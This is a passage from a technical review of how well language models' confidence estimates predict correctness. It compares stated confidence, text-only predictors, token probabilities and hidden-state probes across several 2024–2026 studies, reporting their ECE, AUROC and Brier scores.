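A user who sees only text has to estimate each $z_j$ by asking the question repeatedly and counting the replies. Sam and colleagues prove that with $n$ labelled examples and $k$ samples per question, the error in the fitted weights has two parts, one at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the other to $\sqrt{n}/k$. The error is therefore guaranteed to vanish as $n$ grows only if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$ (about 32 when $n$ is 1,000). They found that sampling lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers. This is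 weak evidence that sampling works well, because the AUROC with exact probabilities was only 0.589, and a loss of 0.02 would be more than a fifth of its margin over chance. They also simulated the samples from GPT-3.5's log-probabilities instead of sending the requests. Ten real samples of each of 50 questions would take 500 requests per answer.

Their evidence on calibration is weaker. They report that on four datasets their predictor generally had a much lower ECE than one based on answer probabilities. However, they trained the regression as if half of all answers were right, to make up for datasets where one outcome is rare. This inflates the confidence when the model is usually wrong. If a model gets 20% of questions right, an answer with a 20% chance of being right gets a score of 50%, and one with a 50% chance gets 80%. A user would need to recalibrate these scores before reading them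 as probabilities.

The method may not work by getting the model to reflect on its answer. When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as a description of wind in an ancient forest, the probability of "yes" still helped predict correctness, though less well. The predictor works as long as the replies vary with correctness, whatever the reason.

### Do these predictors only learn which questions are hard?

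Ulmer and colleagues found that APRICOT performed respectably even when it saw only the question. A predictor that can't see the answer can't tell whether it is right, so APRICOT must have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. One objection to outside predictors in general is that they do little more than this and reveal hardly anything about what the model knows.

Hayes and colleagues list the models' accuracy on each of their 20 benchmarks, so we can calculate how well difficulty alone would predict whether an answer is correct. The middle row below shows the result of scoring every answer with the average accuracy on its benchmark.

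| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.644 |
| Average accuracy of the benchmark | 0 | 0.203 | 0.75 |
| Pinocchio | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.863 |

The benchmark average contains no information about individual answers, yet it beats recalibrated stated confidence on all three metrics. Its ECE is exactly 0 because it uses the test set's own accuracies. A user who estimated them from other labelled examples would do slightly worse. Pinocchio does clearly better than the benchmark average on the Brier score and AUROC, so benchmark difficulty explains much but not all of Pinocchio's performance.

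Difficulty matters even more in a second test, on 700 hard questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.476 for semantic entropy and 0.413 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which requires grey-box access. But the model's accuracy ranged from 2% on one benchmark to 53% on another, and scoring each answer by the model's average accuracy on its benchmark would have given an AUROC of 0.81. Within single benchmarks, Pinocchio still did better than semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.745 compared with 0.474, but its lead was smaller than in the overall figures.

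Hayes and colleagues also tested the objection directly, using 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong. All the answers to one question share its difficulty, so a predictor that ignored the answers would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question. Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.726. To check whether it was favouring the names of the stronger models, the researchers attached each answer to a different model's name. The scores still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.705. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed Pinocchio's overall AUROC by less than 0.02. These tests don't rule out that Pinocchio recognises the stronger models' answers by their style.

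So Pinocchio does use the answers, but little of the information it uses is specific to one model. Removing the model's name from its input lowered the AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.850, and it works on models that were not in its training data. Similarly, Pedapati and colleagues found that a predictor trained on Llama 2's behaviour on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to GPT-4, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4 itself.

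This affects discrimination but not calibration. Giving every tax answer the model's average accuracy on tax questions is calibrated, but someone who asks only tax questions would get the same number every time.

Recalibration also matters when the model or the questions change, because difficulty is learned for particular models and questions. On four open models absent from its training data, Pinocchio kept an average AUROC of 0.810, but its ECE was 0.259. With 100 labelled answers from the new model, Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.076 and isotonic regression to 0.058. When Hayes and colleagues left whole subject areas out of the training data, the ECE in those areas was 0.271, and Platt scaling on about 100 labels reduced it to 0.050. The AUROC was also lower in the unfamiliar areas, and recalibration did not restore it.

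## Evidence that hidden states hold better-calibrated confidence

Pinocchio and the other outside predictors learn from labelled answers but take only text as input. A probe learns from the same kind of labels, but its input is the model's hidden states, so it requires white-box access. Several studies published in 2026 report that probes give far better calibrated confidence than the number the model writes. Most of these studies compare a probe trained on thousands of labelled answers with the model's unadjusted number, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the hidden states.

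### How a probe works

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained language models with an extra output that estimated whether the model knew the answer to a question. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that most later evidence comes from models that don't reason before answering, and concerns how well probes rank answers rather than how well their probabilities match accuracy.

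Xi and colleagues trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered about 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and a third model marked the answers right or wrong. For every answer, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins, when the model has finished its reasoning but has not yet written its final answer. In Qwen3-14B this is a list $h$ of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function:

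$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the average loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. It also penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in the training examples, which probably happened to the hidden-state classifier that Sam and colleagues tested.

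The researcher also has to choose a token and a layer. Xi and colleagues tried seven token positions and every layer. Using TriviaQA questions held out of training, they made a final choice of layer 24 of 40 for Qwen3-14B and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral-3-8B. Many middle layers in each network did about as well, but layers close to the output did worse on unfamiliar sets of questions.

Training on labels calibrates a probe on average, whatever the hidden states contain. The constant $b$ carries no penalty, so at its best value the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero. Writing $y_i$ for 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, that condition is

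$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0$$

About 73.5% of Qwen3-14B's training answers were right, so its probe must give them an average confidence of about 73.5%. It would do so even if the hidden states were random numbers. The hidden states make the confidence vary from one answer to another, and that variation also determines whether the probe stays calibrated when the questions change.

### Four sets of factual questions

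Xi and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers per question. The probes had seen only TriviaQA. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Brier, stated | Brier, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
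| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.416 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 | 0.532 | 0.076 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than stated confidence's, and its AUROC and Brier scores were better in every comparison. For Ministral-3-8B, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.247 on TriviaQA and 0.513 on Natural Questions, while the probe had 0.023 and 0.106.

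The most impressive result is on EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 27%, compared with 73% on TriviaQA. The probe's confidence fell along with accuracy, even though the probe used no labels from EntityQuestions. The model's average stated confidence fell only from about 91% to about 80%.

The ECE of 0.014 was partly luck. Xi and colleagues found 40 versions of the Qwen3-14B probe, with different layers and settings, that did about equally well on held-out TriviaQA questions. The worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions. That is still almost seven times lower than the 0.529 of stated confidence, compared with 38 times lower for the probe that scored 0.014.

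A low ECE can mean little when a model is nearly always wrong, as it was on SimpleQA. Assigning 0% confidence to every answer there would have given an ECE and a Brier score of 0.066, both slightly better than the probe's. The probe's estimates were still far closer to the truth than the model's stated confidence, which averaged more than 70% on these questions.

### Which questions, but not which answers

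Xi and colleagues tested whether the probe can pick out the right answer when a model gives several, as its AUROC of 0.948 might suggest. For each model, they used roughly 1,000 questions that the model had answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They computed the AUROC among the answers to each question, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not affect it.

| Model | Probe | Answer frequency | Stated confidence |
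|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

Answer frequency, the share of sampled answers that agree with a given one, can be computed from text alone and did about as well as the probe. In a related test, Qwen3-14B answered each TriviaQA question 32 times. The answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right 77.1% of the time. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions, so each method missed an available right answer on 10% to 11% of them.

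The probe's high overall AUROC therefore comes mainly from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. Outside predictors such as APRICOT face the same objection. This information is useful in either case, but a predictor that reads only the question might provide some of it.

The probe also gives high confidence to errors that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues trained another probe on multiple-choice questions and tested it with the options in four different orders. On questions where Qwen3-14B mostly chose the same wrong answer in every order, only 4% of its answers were right, but its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's averaged 0.67. Where the model chose the same right answer in every order, stated confidence averaged 0.94 and the probe's averaged 0.91. The probe separated the two groups better than stated confidence did, but a user who saw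 67% would still have trusted most of the mistakes.

The TriviaQA probe gave badly wrong probabilities on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B got 94% of the scored answers right, but the probe's average confidence was only about 55%. The probe's ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because the model was nearly always right. The probe still ranked the answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638. Its ability to rank answers therefore carried over from trivia to mathematics, but correcting its probabilities would have required labelled mathematics answers.

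### Forecasts

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events, such as which stadium would host the second leg of a football tie. Most prompts included news articles from a search, and the model gave an answer with a probability. About 37% of its answers were correct.

Instead of using the hidden state at one token, their best probe combined the states at all tokens up to the end of the reasoning. If $X$ is a table with one row for each of the $N$ tokens, it computes

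$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top (XR)$$

where $L$ and $R$ are trained matrices that each compress a hidden state to 64 numbers. The result is a table of average products, which records how features of the hidden states vary together over the text. A logistic function then turns a weighted sum of its entries into a probability, as in a simpler probe. The method of combining tokens mattered for calibration. Probes that used a trained weighted average of the tokens ranked answers about as well, but they were persistently overconfident despite having the same labels.

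On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The gap came from overconfidence at high stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

In this experiment, the hidden-state probe and the model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage was in its numerical scale. Anyone with labelled forecasts could improve the stated scale by replacing a stated 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%, though Sarfati and colleagues did not test this for the forecasts. They conclude that the model's overconfidence is a failure of self-report rather than self-knowledge, but the same figures fit a model that simply needs recalibration.

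The probe may also have learned something visible in the prompt. A probe applied before the model did any reasoning already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The forecaster got at least 86% of questions right when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% when they didn't. A text-only predictor might learn to recognise prompts whose articles seem to settle the question.

Two other models give better support for hidden states. Without changing the models, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 11,835 labelled responses from each:

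| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

In many of these responses, the reasoning already contained a draft of the answer or a probability, which the probe could use. After the researchers removed these responses, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 0.055, which was too small to rule out chance with the 423 remaining responses.

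### Before and after answering

If a probe only measured the difficulty of the question, it would do no better once the model had answered. Kale (2026) tested this in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* with five open models on nine datasets. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, then solved it, and then estimated the chance that its answer was right. Kale trained separate sets of logistic probes on the hidden states at the end of each request for confidence. Layers 16 to 24 generally worked best, so the clearest signal again came well before the output.

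| Domain | Probe AUROC, before | Probe AUROC, after | Gain over stated AUROC, after | Fall from stated ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The probes improved in all three domains, so the later hidden states either contain information about correctness that the earlier ones lack or make the same information easier to extract. But the answer is also visible as text by then, so the improvement is not yet evidence of information that only white-box access can reveal.

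Stated confidence also tended to improve once the model had answered. The AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics, but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logical reasoning. Kale could not probe Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's hidden states.

Kale also trained a predictor on the earlier hidden states to reproduce the later probe's output. This raised the AUROC on factual questions from 0.696 to 0.731, close to the later probe's 0.756, without requiring the model to write an answer. Predictors trained in one domain did not consistently improve results in another, much as the trivia probe's scale failed on mathematics.

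The ECE results are harder to interpret than the AUROCs, because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of each set. A model that gets 95% of a dataset right and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that dataset, but its ECE would be 0.30 on a selection where only 65% of its answers are right. The probe would not have this problem, because its training labels come from a selection with the same proportions. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, so its rise of 0.07 to 0.15 is the more reliable part of the result.

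### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

A model could have a good internal estimate of its accuracy and still state a poor confidence score if it computed the score from something else. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this separation between internal estimate and stated score in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

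One linear probe used hidden states from prompts that asked only for an answer, and predicted how often the model got the question right over repeated attempts. A second used hidden states from prompts that asked only for a confidence, and predicted the number the model would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, on new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

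Each probe's weights form a direction in the space of hidden states. To compare directions $u$ and $v$, Miao and Ungar used the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, to check for shared information that a pair of single directions would miss. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for sets chosen at random.

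But two probes with weights at right angles can still give similar outputs. If a hidden state had only two numbers, which almost always rose and fell together, a probe using only the first and a probe using only the second would have weights at right angles but would nearly always agree. Real hidden states also contain many numbers that vary together, so the angle between probes' weights is weak evidence about how closely a model's stated confidence follows its accuracy. Kumaran found more direct evidence of a separation between the two, since stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model will give an answer than of whether the answer is correct.

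Miao and Ungar also found a direction that controls the model's stated confidence. They subtracted the average hidden state in low-confidence responses from the average in high-confidence ones, then added multiples of the difference while the model was writing its confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, this lowered average stated confidence from 45% to 18% or raised it to 86%. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

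When Miao and Ungar measured accuracy and confidence directions by this subtraction method, the cosine between them depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26 in one layer when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution. They say that reasoning disrupts the confidence signal. However, they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first. The reversal more likely comes from the wording of the request.

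Finally, they used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they adjusted the hidden states by the amount that should make the model state the probe's estimate. The ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the researchers had trained the probe on labelled answers and recalibrated it with isotonic regression on more of them, advantages that the original stated confidence lacked.

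### When both sides have labels

If a probe beats the model's raw stated confidence, that shows the stated number is a poor estimate. To show that internal access is needed, the probe would have to beat the best method that uses the same labelled answers but only the model's text. Few of these experiments made this comparison.

| Experiment | Stated confidence recalibrated with labels | Sampling consistency |
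|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Matched the probe's ECE on TriviaQA, much worse elsewhere | About equal to the probe within a question; no ECE reported |
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics | Slightly lower ECE than the probe for one model | Not tested |
| Kale | Not tested | Not tested |
| Miao and Ungar | Not tested | SteerConf, without recalibration; higher ECE than the corrected confidence |

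SteerConf is a weak opponent on ECE, since Wang and Zhang found its raw numbers unreliable as probabilities, a weakness that recalibration would address.

Xi and colleagues make the most informative comparison. They recalibrated stated confidence on the same TriviaQA questions that they used to train the probe. They also trained a logistic regression on the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it, the stated confidence and the token probability, which requires grey-box access. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, from a separate run of the probe. "Elsewhere" is the average over EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

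| Score | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, elsewhere | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Regression on surface features | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.948 | 0.795 |

On TriviaQA, recalibrating stated confidence with labels, without using hidden states, removed the whole difference in ECE between it and the probe. The probe's twelvefold improvement over raw stated confidence is therefore not evidence that calibration on familiar questions requires hidden states. The probe's higher AUROC is evidence that it used better information than stated confidence provides, because recalibration could not remove that difference.

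On the other datasets, the probe was also much better calibrated. Isotonic regression learns how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct on TriviaQA, but such answers are correct much less often on EntityQuestions or SimpleQA. After recalibration, Qwen3-14B's average confidence on the three unfamiliar sets was still about twice its accuracy. The same pattern appeared for Ministral-3-8B, with an average ECE of 0.316 for recalibrated confidence and 0.100 for the probe. This is the best evidence in these studies for the value of internal access, because users often ask questions unlike those in any labelled dataset. However, it only covers shifts from one kind of factual question to another, and the failure on MATH-500 shows that a larger shift can make the probe badly calibrated too.

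Recalibrated stated confidence did better on mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a standard set of mathematics problems and tested them on harder competition questions. For one model, a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 on the competition questions, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. Recalibrated stated confidence also sometimes had a lower ECE than the probe on problems like those in training.

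Sampling consistency has been tested less thoroughly. Xi and colleagues compared the probe with answer frequency on the TriviaQA questions where the two disagreed most. On 134 of the 1,000 questions, the probe's average confidence was far higher than the answer frequency. Frequency underestimated accuracy on these questions by 0.38, while the probe overestimated it by 0.08. But accuracy was 77%, so if all the right answers to each question had been grouped together, average frequency would have been at least $0.77^2 \approx 0.59$. It was about 0.39, so the grouping must have counted some right answers as different from one another, perhaps because of their wording. Grouping by meaning, as semantic entropy does, might have removed much of the error.

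On another 23 questions, answer frequency was far higher than the probe's confidence. Frequency overestimated accuracy there by 0.22 and the probe underestimated it by 0.17, so neither had a clear advantage.

None of the four studies trained a predictor on the full text of the questions and answers with the same labels as the probe. The surface features that Xi and colleagues used don't capture what a question is about, information that APRICOT uses to learn where a model tends to fail. Because Xi and colleagues' probe is best at recognising which questions a model can answer, a text-only predictor like APRICOT is the most natural baseline for it.

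## How much of the internal signal is missing from the outputs

A probe that beats a model's stated confidence may still be using information available from the token probabilities or repeated answers. To measure what only the hidden states contain, a researcher has to compare every level of access on the same questions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) did this for questions with one-word answers and found most of the probe's signal in the token probabilities. Studies of factual knowledge have found a wider gap between probes and outputs.

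### The ordering of access levels

When a model has to answer YES or NO, it computes a score for each of the two tokens from its final hidden state $h$. The difference between the scores is the margin,

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = u \cdot h$$

where $u$ is a fixed list of weights. If the decoder picks the more likely of the two tokens, the answer is YES when $m$ is positive and NO when it is negative. The hidden state therefore determines the margin, and the margin determines the answer.

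Someone who sees the hidden state can compute the margin, and someone who sees the margin can work out the answer. An ideal observer, who makes the best use of everything they see, therefore never does worse with more access. Villuri and colleagues base this result on a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. The result holds for the Brier score and for any other measure on which observers score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

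The ordering allows for a gap between the levels but doesn't show that there is one. If the margin already reflects everything in the hidden state that bears on correctness, a grey-box user can do as well as a white-box one. The ordering also doesn't extend to real predictors, which have limited training data. The follow-up questions that Sam and colleagues asked sometimes beat a classifier with access to hidden states. Finally, the ordering applies to a single computation, and a user who asks a further question gets the result of a new one.

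A single answer reveals only whether the margin is positive or negative. Repeated answers at temperature 1 also reveal its size, because if the model gives only these two answers,

$$\Pr(\text{NO}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The model answers NO about 27% of the time when the margin is 1 and about 5% of the time when it is 3, so sampling a one-word answer enough times gives a rough estimate of the margin.

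A longer list of token scores can contain more information than the margin. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that could change the answer, such as how blurred the image was. The scores of further tokens also revealed properties nobody had asked about, such as the object's size or material. They note that users can infer such scores by repeated sampling, although very unlikely tokens would rarely appear.

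### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues used 600 short logic problems, built from 30 proof structures that each appear in 20 topics. They paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differs by one change in meaning, most often a reversal from positive to negative. The model was given the premises and one conclusion, and had to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed.

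Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers contained no information about which conclusions were valid. Its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers then measured how well the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions. They also trained a probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. They did the same for two larger models.

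| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model always answered YES because its margin was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold for YES from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures that had not been used to choose the threshold. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

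Villuri and colleagues describe this repair as needing no internal access, but it does need log-probabilities, which customers who receive only text don't have. Sampling could replace them, but it would take many samples. If the average margin is close to 2.93, their figures imply that at temperature 1 the model would answer NO about 7% of the time to a typical invalid conclusion and about 3% of the time to a typical valid one. Ten samples would often contain no NO answers for either conclusion. A hundred would contain about seven for the invalid conclusion and three for the valid one, with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.8, which is enough to recover a good part of the margin's information but not all.

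Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin fell almost to zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly moved the scores relative to the threshold. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8% without reasoning. A probe might have done better on the hidden states after reasoning, but a text-only user can get much of the missing information by changing the prompt.

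Part of the probe's signal had little to do with logic. When the model was given only the conclusion, a probe on its hidden states still had an AUROC of 0.817, because adding a negation often makes a sentence less plausible. Measuring the overlap in wording between conclusion and premises gave 0.759 without any access to the model. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles. In those cases, the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

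In the 8B model, most of the loss occurs between the margin and the answer. Half of the conclusions are valid, so the AUROC of a YES or NO answer equals its accuracy. This was 0.943 when the model had to choose one of the two. The margin's AUROC was 0.037 higher, and the probe's was another 0.008 above that. Free text lost more, because 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

These results favour log-probabilities over hidden states and suggest that useful scores don't require white-box access. They don't show that a single text answer is enough, since it was worthless for the 0.6B model. They also cover only discrimination. Villuri and colleagues use "calibration" to mean moving the threshold of a yes-or-no decision, and they report no expected calibration error.

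The probe's small lead at 8B is also hard to interpret, because the margin already had an AUROC of 0.980, which left little room for improvement. The probe still closed about 40% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. At 4B, the probe was right on about 52 of the 82 verdicts the model got wrong, but it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right, so it raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

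### Wrong threshold, unread signal or no signal

Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers can be no better than chance.

| Reason | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | One fitted number, or a better prompt |
| Signal not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
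| No signal | Low | Low | Nothing in the hidden states a linear probe can find |

The smallest model failed on the logic problems mainly because its threshold was wrong, though a small part of the internal signal also didn't reach its output. To test how general this was, the researchers varied the wording, answer labels and order of options for five models. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied far less than accuracy did. So when a black-box user changes a prompt and gets very different answers, the threshold may have shifted while the model still separates valid from invalid conclusions about as well as before.

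Adjusting the threshold can't fix every failure of the margin. When the labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.97, and a handful of labelled examples would be enough to show that this is needed.

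*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) gives evidence that hidden states contain information missing from models' answers. It identifies one set of directions in the hidden states that reflects which option is probably correct, and another that reflects which option the model will choose. Across eight benchmarks, the less the two were aligned, the further the model's answers fell short of what a probe could predict. Adjusting the hidden states to align the two made the models more accurate, but a black-box user cannot make this adjustment.

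In a maze task from Villuri and colleagues, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. The wrong positions are the correct endpoints of other problems, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin captured only part of the signal the probe found. On paths of four to six moves, these fell to 0.538 and 0.581, which suggests that the model had hardly worked out the answer even internally.

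The lead of 0.118 on the short paths is the largest in the study. It occurs where the model can do only part of the task, which is when users are most likely to need an uncertainty estimate. The narrow gap on logic at 4B and 8B may therefore depend on how close those models are to solving every problem.

### Answers that the model writes itself

Villuri and colleagues limited the model to one-word answers because they had found a problem with experiments in which it writes a full answer. They asked models to write the conclusion that follows from the premises, then trained probes to predict whether that conclusion was right. For comparison, they trained a predictor on ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format.

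When the researchers graded answers by counting shared keywords, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 on unfamiliar problems, and the probe had 0.856. When two frontier models graded the answers instead, agreeing at least 99% of the time, the features did much better than the probe for the 4B model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under the strict standard. Adding the hidden states to the features gave no improvement. Before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

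The labels were also a problem, because the keyword method counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword labels partly reflect how an answer is worded, and hidden states also encode wording, so a probe can predict the label without detecting whether the answer is correct.

The result depends on how these models fail. They often wrote fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone can recognise from the text. By contrast, a wrong answer to a trivia question usually looks just like a right one, and its length would not reveal the error. The audit shows why a probe needs a text-only predictor as a baseline. It doesn't show that hidden states contain nothing extra about written answers, and the researchers don't claim it does.

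### Factual answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found much larger gaps. They let models answer freely and located the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. A probe on the last of these tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than probes at other positions. The table compares that probe's AUROC with those of the best of their main token scores and the better of two versions of P(True). WinoBias tests whether a model resolves pronouns correctly when the answer goes against a gender stereotype.

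| Model and dataset | Best token score | Best P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The researchers trained each probe on the same dataset they tested it on, while the token scores used no labels. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the best token score. Probes transferred mostly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. These results slightly overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, in case the signal had reversed.

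Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This helped most when the right answer was not the model's most common one, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. Sampling consistency fails on these questions because it favors the most common answer. The gain over all questions can be much smaller, as Xi and colleagues found for TriviaQA.

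Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge in a way that makes the levels of access comparable. For each question, they collected right answers $A$ and wrong answers $W$, and counted how often a score $S$ puts a right answer above a wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, w) \text{ with } S(a) > S(w)}{|A| \times |W|}$$

This measure resembles an AUROC within a single question. The study used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who someone is married to or which company makes a product. It drew 1,000 candidate answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it was missing.

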